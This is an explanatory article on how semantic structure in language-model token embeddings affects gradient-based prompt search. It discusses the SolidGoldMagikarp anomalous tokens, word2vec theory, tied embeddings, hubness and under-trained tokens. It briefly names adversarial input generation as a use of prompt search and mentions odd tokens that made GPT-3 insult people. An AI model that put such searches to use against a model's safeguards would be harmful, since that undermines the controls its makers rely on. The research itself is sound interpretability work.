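# Semantic structure in token embedding spaces and its role in searching for prompts

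## Tokens, embeddings and the claim to be tested

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compute with numbers, so they must first replace each piece of a text with a vector. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which can also be seen as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Training determines where these points lie, and pieces of text with related meanings often end up close together. This tendency is called semantic coherence.

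One proposed use of semantic coherence is in prompt search, the automatic search for an input (a prompt) that makes a model produce a chosen output. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) presented a method of prompt search and wrote that it works only because the vectors are coherent in this way. Their LessWrong post is better known for odd tokens, such as the one in its title, that made GPT-3 evade questions and insult people, and it spends only a few sentences on coherence. The claim matters because, if it is right, searching a model for hidden knowledge or failures depends on how the vectors for its vocabulary happen to be arranged.

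### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, a separate program that runs before the model, cuts text into tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or symbol from a fixed set called the model's vocabulary, whose size is written V. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens. The newer Qwen-2.5 models tested in *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) have 151,936. Common words usually have their own token, but many tokens are fragments, such as "ysics" and "ignty" (the end of "sovereignty") in GPT-2's vocabulary. Every token has an index number, but the numbers are only labels, so tokens with adjacent numbers may have nothing in common.

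The vectors sit in a table E with V rows and d columns. Row i is the embedding of token i, and d is the number of dimensions. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768, so the table holds about 38.6 million numbers, all of them learned in training. When token i comes in, the model copies out row i:

$$e_i = E[i]$$

A token can also be written as a "one-hot" vector, which has V entries, with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by E gives row i, the same result as the lookup. The multiplication also works for a mixture of two tokens, such as a vector with 0.5 in one position and 0.5 in another, whereas the lookup works only for single tokens. Several search methods rely on such mixtures.

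An embedding takes no account of context. "Bank" gets the same vector next to "river" as next to "loan", and the later layers of the network have to sort out the difference. At the far end, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary by comparing its final internal vector with a second set of learned vectors, the unembeddings. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities for the next token:

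$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Some models, including GPT-2, have tied embeddings, which means they use the same table to represent input tokens and to score possible output tokens. Others have untied embeddings and learn a separate table for each use. This affects what one can conclude from the geometry, since a tied table has to suit both uses.

Closeness between embeddings has two common measures. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points:

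$$\|u-v\| = \sqrt{\sum_k (u_k - v_k)^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are and measures only the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It can disagree with Euclidean distance about which vectors are close. The vector (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 with (10, 0) and 0 with (0, 1), but it lies 9 units from the first and only about 1.4 from the second. Normalising the vectors, which means rescaling each to length 1, removes this disagreement. The squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. Which token is "nearest" therefore depends on the measure and on whether the vectors were normalised first.

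### Why gradients suit pixels better than tokens

To search for a prompt, one needs a number for how far the model still is from the wanted output. That number is the loss. For a target output of m tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and a prompt x, the usual choice is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target after that prompt. With a target of one token, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Other goals need other losses. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) takes a whole probability distribution over the next token as the target and minimises the divergence between that distribution and the model's own. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) applies the idea to reward models, which grade the answers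 of other models, and searches for the responses with the highest and lowest grades.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every number a small step against its slope, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The technique is attractive because one backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, which gives a useful direction even in a space of thousands of dimensions.

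Images are well suited to optimisation by small adjustments. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains feature visualisation, a technique in which a researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase some output of an image classifier, such as the score for the class "goldfish" or the activity of a single neuron. An image is still an image after a pixel becomes slightly brighter, and so is every point on the line between two images. If the calculation gives a brightness of 127.3 and a screen can show only whole numbers, rounding to 127 makes no noticeable difference.

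Tokens have no values in between. There is no token number 23,154.3, and token 23,155 is not a slightly altered version of token 23,154. *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation* (Denamganaï and Subr, 2026) explains that gradients can flow back as far as the embedding vector, but the slope of the loss with respect to the index i is undefined, because i takes only whole values. The paper identifies a second break at the output, where the model makes another discrete choice by picking the next token. A search can often avoid this second break. Computing the loss above means placing the target tokens in the model's input one after another and reading off their probabilities, so the model never has to pick a token.

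The break at the input is harder to get around. A searcher can adjust the embeddings themselves by gradient descent, but after the first step the adjusted vector no longer equals any row of E. A sequence of such free vectors is a soft prompt. The model can process it, but no text produces it, so nobody can type or read it. A prompt made of actual tokens is a hard prompt, and the embedding of an actual token is a legal token embedding. The simplest way to turn a soft prompt into a hard one is projection, or rounding, which replaces each free vector with the nearest legal token embedding but doesn't guarantee that the loss stays low.

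### The size of the search

Stated exactly, the problem is to choose n tokens so that the loss on the target is as small as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{V}^n} L(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, and the number of candidates is $|\mathcal{V}|^n$. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so trying every single-token prompt on a small model takes little compute. For ten tokens, the number of candidates is $50{,}257^{10}$, or about 1.03 × 10⁴⁷. A machine that scored a billion prompts a second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to score them all.

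The count overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a searcher who wants a particular output needs only a good enough prompt, and there may be very many of those. Denamganaï and Subr criticise earlier work for marking a search as failed whenever it returned a prompt different from the experimenters' original, even if the returned prompt produced the right output.

In another respect, the count is too high, because some token sequences change when they are converted to text and back. Suppose a search returns the token "ph" followed by the token "ysics". Together they spell "physics", and a tokenizer that has a single token for the whole word will encode the text as that token, so the model receives a different input from the one the search scored. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), which searches for text that brings back facts its authors had edited in a model, therefore accepts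 only sequences that this conversion leaves unchanged: $\text{tok}(\text{dec}(a)) = a$, where dec turns tokens into text and tok turns text into tokens.

Size alone does not make the search hopeless, though. Skapars and colleagues worked on a stricter version of the problem, in which the search has to recover the exact prompt behind a given set of logits. Two unknown tokens allow 2.5 billion possibilities, and 100,000 random guesses would cover only 0.004% of them. Their gradient-based search always found the right pair in fewer than 1,000 attempts, on a small model trained on children's stories. Something must be guiding the search for it to succeed in so few attempts, and Rumbelow and Watkins's remark about semantic coherence offers a possible explanation.

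### Rumbelow and Watkins's prompt generation

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins developed their method over two months at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and published it as a prototype in February 2023. They introduced it through feature visualisation. An input optimised for the "goldfish" output of VGG, an image classifier, has scales and fins, though it is not a picture of any particular goldfish. Researchers can use this image to see what the classifier has learned. If it showed only water, they would know that the classifier detects where goldfish live and would probably mislabel a photograph of a pond.

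Rumbelow and Watkins apply the idea to text. The target completion takes the place of the goldfish class, and the search adjusts the prompt's embeddings to raise the probability of that completion. As with the images, they do not require realistic inputs, so the resulting prompt need not resemble a sentence anyone would write.

Left alone, such a search would settle on a soft prompt. The post names two countermeasures: regularisation, and "explicit coercion" to keep the vectors near legal tokens while the optimisation runs. Regularisation in general means adding a penalty to the loss, or a constraint, so that the optimiser prefers solutions of a certain kind. A penalty suited to this problem might look like

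$$L(e_1, \dots, e_n) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{n} \min_i \|e_k - E[i]\|,$$

where the second term grows as each free vector moves away from its nearest token, and λ sets how much that matters against reaching the target. This is an illustration of the type; the post gives no formula and refers readers to its code for the details.

The analogy with images is looser than it first appears. Image researchers also regularise their searches, because an unconstrained search tends to produce a noisy pattern that strongly activates the network but means nothing to a person, as *Feature Visualization* describes. But that pattern is still an image, and showing it to the classifier again produces the same response. A vector that lies between tokens doesn't correspond to any text, so a text search must force its vectors to match actual tokens to produce a usable prompt, whereas an image search needs regularisation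 only to make the result easier to interpret.

The two said in the comments under the post that they had normalised the embeddings and confined the search to the normalised space, and that this improved performance. One commenter asked what normalising meant here, since GPT-2's token vectors have very different lengths and rescaling them all would presumably break the model. The question has some bearing on the claim because, if the comparison ignores length, the token "nearest" to a free vector is the one at the smallest angle to it, so the search relies on closeness of direction.

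Rumbelow and Watkins named three uses for the method. It could elicit knowledge, meaning that the prompts it finds for a word would reveal what the model associates with that word. It could generate adversarial inputs, which push a model into output its makers did not intend. It could also automate the search for prompts that people otherwise write by trial and error, for example in connection with fine-tuning, the further training of a model for a particular purpose. Eliciting knowledge is the most demanding use, because a prompt can show what a model associates with a word only if its tokens are related to the reason the model responds. An adversarial input only has to produce the unwanted output, whatever the input looks like. Other commenters remarked that gradient-guided prompt search was not new and pointed to work from 2019, so an explanation of why such searches succeed could be checked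 against older methods.

### Three claims in one explanation

The post's account of why the method works runs together three statements that can be true or false separately:

1. Tokens with related meanings lie close together in embedding space.
2. Legal tokens are sparse in that space, and this gets in the way of optimisation.
3. The closeness of related tokens is what makes the search possible.

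The first can be tested by measurement. Rumbelow and Watkins based it on k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting points into groups, which gave them many stable clusters of related tokens. But "tend to be found close together" doesn't specify how strong the tendency is, and it might hold for months and surnames but not for word fragments like "ysics". It might also hold in one model's table and be faint in another's.

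Token embeddings are trivially sparse in one sense, because a finite set of points fills none of a continuous space, whether it has 50,257 points or a billion. A vector chosen at random will almost never be a token's embedding. This sparsity only obstructs the search for prompts if the low-loss regions that gradient descent finds lie away from the token embeddings, so that rounding to a token undoes the reduction in loss. Both the distance between tokens and how sharply the loss changes across that distance matter.

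In the third and boldest statement, which is about cause, the post calls the method "only possible because token embedding space has a kind of semantic coherence". It supports this with clusters of related tokens and with successful prompts, but reports no experiment connecting the two, such as scrambling the order of the embedding table to see whether the search fails, or comparing a more coherent model with a less coherent one. The successes would also fit a different explanation, in which the loss varies smoothly enough that its slope at one token roughly predicts the loss at another, whatever the two tokens mean. The word "only" also makes the claim easy to refute, since it would be false if a search did equally well in a model whose embeddings had no semantic order. Even then, a weaker claim could be true, because closeness might still help methods that let vectors move away from token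 embeddings and then return them to the nearest token, as Rumbelow and Watkins's method does.

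## Why training places related tokens near each other

A language model learns its token embeddings from text alone, without labels marking which tokens are related. If "Monday" ends up near "Tuesday" in the embedding table, the cause must be how people use the two words. Researchers understand this best for word2vec, a simple program for making word vectors. The explanation is less complete for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

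### Words that share contexts

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. Someone who has never seen the word "rooibos" can guess that it is a drink from the phrases "a pot of rooibos" and "she sipped her rooibos".

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, turns the hypothesis into a training procedure. Its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives every word two vectors: $w$ for the word itself, and $c$ for the same word when it serves as context for another. The program slides a window along the text and collects each pair of a word and a neighbour. For every real pair it also draws k context words at random. It then adjusts the vectors to maximise

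$$\log \sigma(w \cdot c) + k \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(-w \cdot c_N)\right],$$

where $c_N$ is a random context and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a dot product into the probability that a pair is real. Real pairs therefore get high dot products and random pairs get low ones.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which values these dot products approach. Let #(w,c) be the number of times a pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the totals for the word and the context, and |D| the number of all pairs. Collecting every term that involves one particular pair, and writing x for its dot product, gives

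$$\ell(x) = \#(w,c)\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\log\sigma(-x).$$

The first term pulls x up in proportion to how often the pair occurs. The second pulls it down in proportion to how often the pair would occur by chance. The two pulls balance where the derivative is zero, and since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$, that happens at

$$w \cdot c = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k.$$

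The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the word and the context. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if more often and negative if less. The shifted PMI values form a matrix with a row for every word and a column for every context. Word2vec in effect splits this matrix into the product of two smaller ones, a table of word vectors and a table of context vectors. The factorisation is "implicit" because the program never builds the large matrix.

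### A small example

Suppose a text yields 100 pairs, with these counts:

| | drink | cup | ride | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| coffee | 20 | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| bus | 8 | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 24 | 36 | 100 |

By chance, "tea" and "drink" would occur together 20 × 40 / 100 = 8 times. They actually do so 12 times, so their PMI is ln(12/8), or 0.41. The same calculation for every cell gives:

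| | drink | cup | ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.41 | 0.22 | −1.28 |
| coffee | 0.22 | 0.51 | −1.28 |
| bus | −0.69 | −1.57 | 0.73 |

If k = 1, so that log k is zero, and the vectors have three dimensions, one exact solution gives the three contexts the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each word's vector is then its row in the second table. The vectors for "tea" and "coffee" are 0.34 apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, while those for "tea" and "bus" are 2.91 apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.62. "Tea" and "coffee" are close even though they never appear next to each other in the counts and "coffee" is twice as common. A larger k would subtract the same amount from every cell and leave the distances between rows unchanged.

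Stretching all the word vectors in some direction and shrinking the context vectors to match gives another exact solution, which preserves every dot product but changes the distances between words. Two words with identical rows must still get identical vectors, as long as the context vectors span the whole space. If the rows are merely similar, the distance between the words depends on which solution training reaches. Levy and Goldberg wrote that they knew of no formal proof that the method gives similar words a high dot product.

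Vectors used in practice are also much too short for an exact solution. Levy and Goldberg's experiments on English Wikipedia used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors with between 100 and 1,000 dimensions. With k = 1, training ended 31.4% away from the best possible value of the objective at 100 dimensions and 7.4% away at 1,000. Because frequent pairs weigh more in the objective, the errors fall mostly on rare pairs.

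### Predicting the geometry from word counts

Which compromise does training settle on? Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a simplified word2vec, with an approximate loss and a single table for words and contexts. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the simplified model factorises the matrix

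$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

$M^*$ is close to PMI when a pair occurs about as often as chance predicts. But PMI falls to minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, whereas $M^*$ stops at −2, so rare pairs cannot dominate the result. Training learns the strongest patterns in the matrix one at a time until it has used all the embedding dimensions. On Wikipedia, the three strongest patterns corresponded roughly to biography, government and geography.

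The approximation works well in practice. On a standard test of analogies ("man is to woman as king is to what?"), word2vec scored 68.0%. Vectors that Karkada and colleagues computed directly from $M^*$, without training word2vec, scored 66.3%, while vectors from the plain PMI matrix scored only 8.4%. At least for this test, a table of how often words occur together contains nearly all the information that word2vec learns.

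In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used the same statistics to derive the shapes that groups of related tokens form. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. Each month's row in the matrix is then a shifted copy of the others, and the main patterns in such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. Plotting the slowest sine against the slowest cosine puts the months on a circle in calendar order. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so they lie along an open curve.

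The circle survived when the researchers reset every co-occurrence between two months to its chance level. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order, although the analysis left out "May" because of its other meaning. The information comes from the rest of the vocabulary, so two words can end up close together without ever sharing a sentence. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why analogies similarly persist after all the word pairs that take part in them are removed from the text.

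It is less clear how far this carries over to the embedding tables of language models. Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, but they looked at its internal activity after it had processed tokens in context, in phrases such as "The month of the year is January". The result therefore does not establish that Gemma's input table has circles too.

### The output table of a transformer

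A transformer learns to predict the next token, using the same loss as prompt search but with the actual next token as the target. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) connects this setting with the older theory by treating context and word vectors as learned together. For the output table, though, the gradient alone explains most of what happens.

Let h be the model's final internal vector, or hidden state, at some point in a text, and let $u_i$ be the unembedding of token i, so that the logit is $z_i = u_i \cdot h$. If the next token is y, the gradient of the loss for row i is

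$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y])\,h,$$

where the bracketed 1 is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Put in words, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the actual occurrence, times the hidden state. Gradient descent moves against it, so the row of the correct token moves towards h and every other row moves away, in proportion to how much probability the model wasted on it.

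Suppose the phrase "a cup of" appears ten times, each time with the same h, and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.3, "coffee" 0.2 and "bus" 0.01. In the text, "tea" follows four times, "coffee" four times and something else twice. With the probabilities held fixed, the row for "tea" moves a total of 10 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 1 unit along h, the row for "coffee" moves 2 units and the row for "bus" moves −0.1. A single occurrence of "tea" moves the row for "coffee" backwards along h, but over all ten occasions the two rows move closer together because the model underestimated "coffee" by more, so its row moves further.

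The same reasoning works for any two tokens a and b that are equally likely to come next in every context. Their actual occurrences cancel on average, which leaves

$$\Delta(u_a - u_b) = -\eta \sum_h (p_a - p_b)\,h,$$

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the contexts. The model gives a the higher probability exactly when $(u_a - u_b) \cdot h$ is positive, so for small steps each context shrinks the difference between the two rows along its own h. The rows converge in every direction that the hidden states use. In directions that no hidden state uses, nothing pulls them together.

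In this argument, tokens are "related" if they follow the same contexts, because training brings such tokens together in the output table. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they fit into many of the same sentences, so they should end up fairly close. A fragment like "ignty" occurs in hardly any word but one, so there is no obvious token for it to end up near. The theory therefore predicts strong clusters for months and surnames, but gives much less reason to expect them among word fragments.

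### The input table

The gradient reaches a token's input embedding only through the positions where that token stands in the text:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E[i]} = \sum_{t:\,x_t = i} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t and $e_t$ is the vector that enters the network there. If token i is missing from a batch of training text, the sum is empty and the loss does not change the token's input row. The loss still changes its output row, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability at every position.

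If two tokens are interchangeable, meaning that they occur in the same contexts and the same text follows them, the network has to make the same predictions whichever one appears. The average loss is therefore the same function of the embedding for both tokens, and gradient descent moves both embeddings to reduce that function.

That makes similar vectors likely, but the argument is weaker than the output argument. The loss now depends on each row through the whole network, so it may have several minima, and two rows with different random starting values could end up at different ones. If the loss is flat in some direction, the random difference in that direction remains. Rare tokens also get few updates, so their vectors may stay close to their starting values.

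The input and output embedding tables capture slightly different kinds of similarity. A token's output row depends on the text that comes before it, while its input row depends on how the token helps the network predict the text after it. "A" and "an" follow much the same words, so their output rows should be close, but their input rows have to differ enough for the network to predict whether the next word starts with a vowel sound.

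### One table for both uses

With tied embeddings, a single row receives the sum of the input and output gradients. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the output gradient is much stronger early in training. They followed an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through its first 20,000 steps. By then, the average cosine similarity between rows and their starting values was about 0.56 for the output table and 0.87 for the input table, so the output rows had changed direction much more. A tied table therefore resembles an untied model's output table more than its input table. This bias shrank when they scaled up the input gradients during training, which is good evidence that the imbalance causes it.

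So the clusters in a tied table may mainly reflect which tokens the model predicts in the same contexts. This matters for prompt search, which works on inputs. GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models tie their embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues list Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, and OLMo 2 and 3 among the models that keep separate tables, and Qwen3 ties them only in versions with up to 4 billion parameters.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, raised a version of this objection in a comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's post. He thought their clustering results were an artefact of how GPT-2 was trained and would not carry over to GPT-3, which, according to someone who had worked on it, had untied embeddings. His argument was about the odd tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary includes 99 tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, a public imitation of the model's training text.

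Nanda argued that in an untied model, the input row of such a token gets no gradient and stays close to its random starting value. He believed that weight decay, a routine shrinking of a model's weights towards zero, does not apply to embeddings, so nothing else would move the row. The output row constantly gets a gradient towards a lower logit, because any probability the model gives to the token is wasted. Training can lower the logit by giving the token a tiny vector and a large negative bias, or a large vector that points against a direction present in every hidden state.

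In a tied model, only the output gradient acts on these tokens, so their embeddings reflect the pressure never to predict them, not how the model processes them as input. Another LessWrong post, *explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random*, conjectures that such tokens lie inside the cloud of embeddings. A logit is a dot product, which is largest at the edge of the cloud, so a token in the interior could never be the model's top prediction.

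Nanda's explanation fits the odd tokens well. It is a weaker argument against clusters of ordinary tokens, because gradients push interchangeable tokens towards similar vectors even in an untied input table. GPT-J, an open model, combines GPT-2's tokenizer with untied embeddings, so researchers can check whether its input table has clusters.

### Models with a meaningless input table

A model can also learn without semantic structure in its input table. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, drew each token as a small black-and-white picture of its characters, compressed the pictures into vectors, and kept those vectors frozen while training the rest of the network. The vectors clustered by token length. Even so, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had nearly the same loss curve as an otherwise identical model with a trainable input table.

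Bochkov also claims that frozen embeddings improve reasoning, because the frozen model scored 22.29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while its twin scored 11.37%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Both models scored below that, so their results provide very little evidence about reasoning.

The pictures still contain some useful information, since "cat" and "cats" look alike. A smaller model whose frozen pictures were random noise, and so lacked this information, also learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. Some order in the input table apparently makes training easier, and order by spelling seems to help about as much as order by meaning. These models were all small, with at most 0.5 billion parameters and about 9 billion tokens of training text, and larger ones might behave differently.

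Training therefore tends to make the input table coherent, but a network can learn to predict text without that coherence. A model with a frozen noise table would also be a good test of the word "only" in Rumbelow and Watkins's claim. Bochkov, however, was interested in where meaning arises during training and did not try to search for prompts.

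## What measurements of trained embedding tables show

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can measure its embedding table without running the model. Researchers have done this for models released between 2019 and 2024, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They found many groups of related tokens, but also groups of tokens that are alike only in spelling, and a few tokens that seem close to every other token.

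### Clusters and the tokens at their centres

K-means, the method behind Rumbelow and Watkins's clusters, starts from k random centres. It assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens (their centroid), and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. It returns k clusters from any data, even random noise, so finding clusters proves little. Clusters that recur from different random starts are better evidence. Rumbelow and Watkins found many that did, which suggests that the groups really exist in the table. The claim that the groups are semantic rests on their own reading of the contents. They describe the clusters in a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), as mostly "semantically coherent, or semi-coherent".

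To check what each cluster was about, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to its centroid. The same few tokens kept coming up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". They had no visible connection with the clusters whose centroids they were nearest to, and usually belonged to other clusters. Many of them were among the tokens closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors.

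That was true of two of the three models they examined. The table gives Euclidean distances from the overall centroid:

| Model | Average token | Example of an odd token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 3.39 | 1.53 ("externalToEVA") |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 ("SolidGoldMagikarp") |
| GPT2-xl | 1.84 | 3.34 ("rawdownload") |

In GPT2-xl, the odd tokens are among the farthest from the centroid, and the nearest are common words such as "It" and "There". Even GPT2-small has some odd tokens near its outer edge, such as "inventoryQuantity" at a distance of 5.23. The two models have the same vocabulary and both tie their embeddings, so neither vocabulary nor tying can explain the difference between them. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the odd tokens had barely moved from their starting values, which may have differed between the models.

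They also asked each model to repeat 85 odd tokens after three worked examples. GPT2-small repeated 21% of them, GPT-J 20% and GPT2-xl 51%. All three repeated at least 82% of ordinary words. Being near the centroid may make a token harder to repeat, as the two proposed, but three models are too few to tell.

A cluster with an unrelated token at its centre sounds like a poor cluster, but a little geometry shows that it need not be. Put the overall centroid at the origin and suppose that every ordinary token lies at distance 1 from it. If a cluster's centre lies at distance a, its members' average squared distance from that centre is

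$$1 - a^2,$$

and $a^2$ is the average cosine similarity between members. A token at the origin is closer to the centre than a typical member is whenever $a^2$ is below one half. For example, a cluster with an average similarity of 0.4 has its centre 0.63 from the origin, while its members lie about 0.77 from the centre. Unrelated tokens would have an average similarity near 0, so this cluster is quite coherent, and an odd token can still be the one nearest to its centre.

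### Hubs

When Rumbelow and Watkins listed the nearest neighbours of almost any token by cosine similarity, the same odd tokens also appeared. A commenter recognised this as hubness, which Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) define in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* as the tendency of a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others.

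Hubness is the tendency of a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of many others, and it is common in spaces with many dimensions. One can measure it by counting, for each point x, how many other points have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, so if a few points have very high counts, many others must have low ones. One commenter mentioned music retrieval researchers who struggled to explain why their system kept returning the Joni Mitchell song "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter".

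The cause is easiest to see from an exact identity. If c is the centroid of V embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_V$, then for any point x

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_j \|x - e_j\|^2 = \|x - c\|^2 + \frac{1}{V}\sum_j \|e_j - c\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every x, so a point near the centroid is closer to the tokens, on average, than a point farther out. In GPT-J, tokens lie about 1 from the centroid, and two typical tokens are about 1.4 apart. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is only about 1.0 from a typical token, so another token must lie within that distance of the typical token to be a closer neighbor.

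This matters little in three dimensions, because distances vary widely and most points have some neighbours much closer than the average. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated points are nearly the same distance apart, so a token that is slightly closer to the others appears at the top of many nearest-neighbour lists.

Hubness explains why tokens near the centroid appear on so many nearest-neighbor lists, but not why they are near the centroid or why GPT-3 produced insults when prompted with them. It also fits GPT2-xl badly. By the same identity, "rawdownload" is about 3.8 from a typical token in that model, while two typical tokens are about 2.6 apart. In Euclidean distance, it should therefore appear on very few lists, apart from those of other odd tokens.

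The warning applies to prompt search because projection is a nearest-neighbour lookup. A model itself makes only one large-scale comparison, between its final internal vector and the unembeddings, and Nielsen and colleagues treat this case separately. The hubs there are frequent tokens that suit the context, so they are often reasonable predictions. A hub in a researcher's nearest-neighbour list may have no such connection with the vector.

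### A direction that tokens share

Embeddings also tend to point partly in the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Suppose that each embedding is the sum of a vector m shared by all tokens and a vector specific to that token, and that all these vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Two unrelated tokens then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but without m it would be 0. In some models, a few dimensions with very large values have much the same effect and almost entirely determine the cosine similarity.

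Subtracting the average embedding from every row removes the part that all the embeddings share. Euclidean distances do not change, because the average cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another. Cosine similarities can change a great deal, so a value of 0.5 means little without a baseline from unrelated tokens in the same table. Anisotropy can also create hubs. A token at the centroid points along the shared direction, so it has a fairly high cosine similarity with most of the vocabulary.

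Training itself produces some of this shared direction, because when a token never appears in the training text, the output gradient only pushes its unembedding away from the hidden states. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, infer that the unembeddings of all such tokens should move away from the model's average output vector and end up pointing the same way. They used this prediction to find under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but were almost absent from the training text.

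### Finding under-trained tokens from the table alone

For models with tied embeddings, Land and Bartolo started with tokens they knew were unused, such as placeholders reserved for later use. They averaged these tokens' embeddings and ranked the rest of the vocabulary by cosine distance from the average, treating the closest tokens as suspect.

For untied models they mostly used the length of the input embedding. If a token never appears in training, this length stays at its starting value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. Models differ in whether weight decay is applied to embeddings, although Neel Nanda had assumed that it is not. The first version of OLMo did not apply it to embeddings, version 1.7 did, and the Pythia models applied it only to weights used in the current step.

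Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each vocabulary. They wrote repetitive prompts that would lead a model to repeat a normal token with high probability, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability above 1%. When they tested every token in OLMo 1.7, 191 failed, compared with 175 when they tested only the top 2%, so the narrower test missed few.

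The number of confirmed tokens varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 999 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 2,540 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 5,117 |

The main cause of under-trained tokens, besides vocabulary size, seems to be a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX used the same dataset for both and has hardly any under-trained tokens. GPT-J used GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on other text, and has three times as many as GPT-2 XL. "SolidGoldMagikarp" tested as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. LessWrong users were still reporting anomalous tokens in DeepSeek-V3 in January 2025.

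OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could also compare their indicators with how often each token occurred in it. The two were strongly correlated over the whole range of frequencies. An embedding table therefore contains a good record of how common each token was, and two tokens may have similar embeddings partly because both are rare.

### Tokens inside the cloud

The LessWrong post conjecturing that odd tokens lie inside the cloud of embeddings also tested the idea on GPT-J. Its author drew 3 million random directions and recorded which token lay farthest along each one. A token inside the cloud can never be the farthest. As a control, he repeated the experiment with random vectors in place of the embeddings.

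If every token were equally likely to win, each would win about 60 times. In the control, every vector won at least 16 times. Among GPT-J's tokens, 510 never won, while others won as many as 1,760 times. The 510 included 85 (64%) of the 133 strangest tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, compared with 1% of the whole vocabulary.

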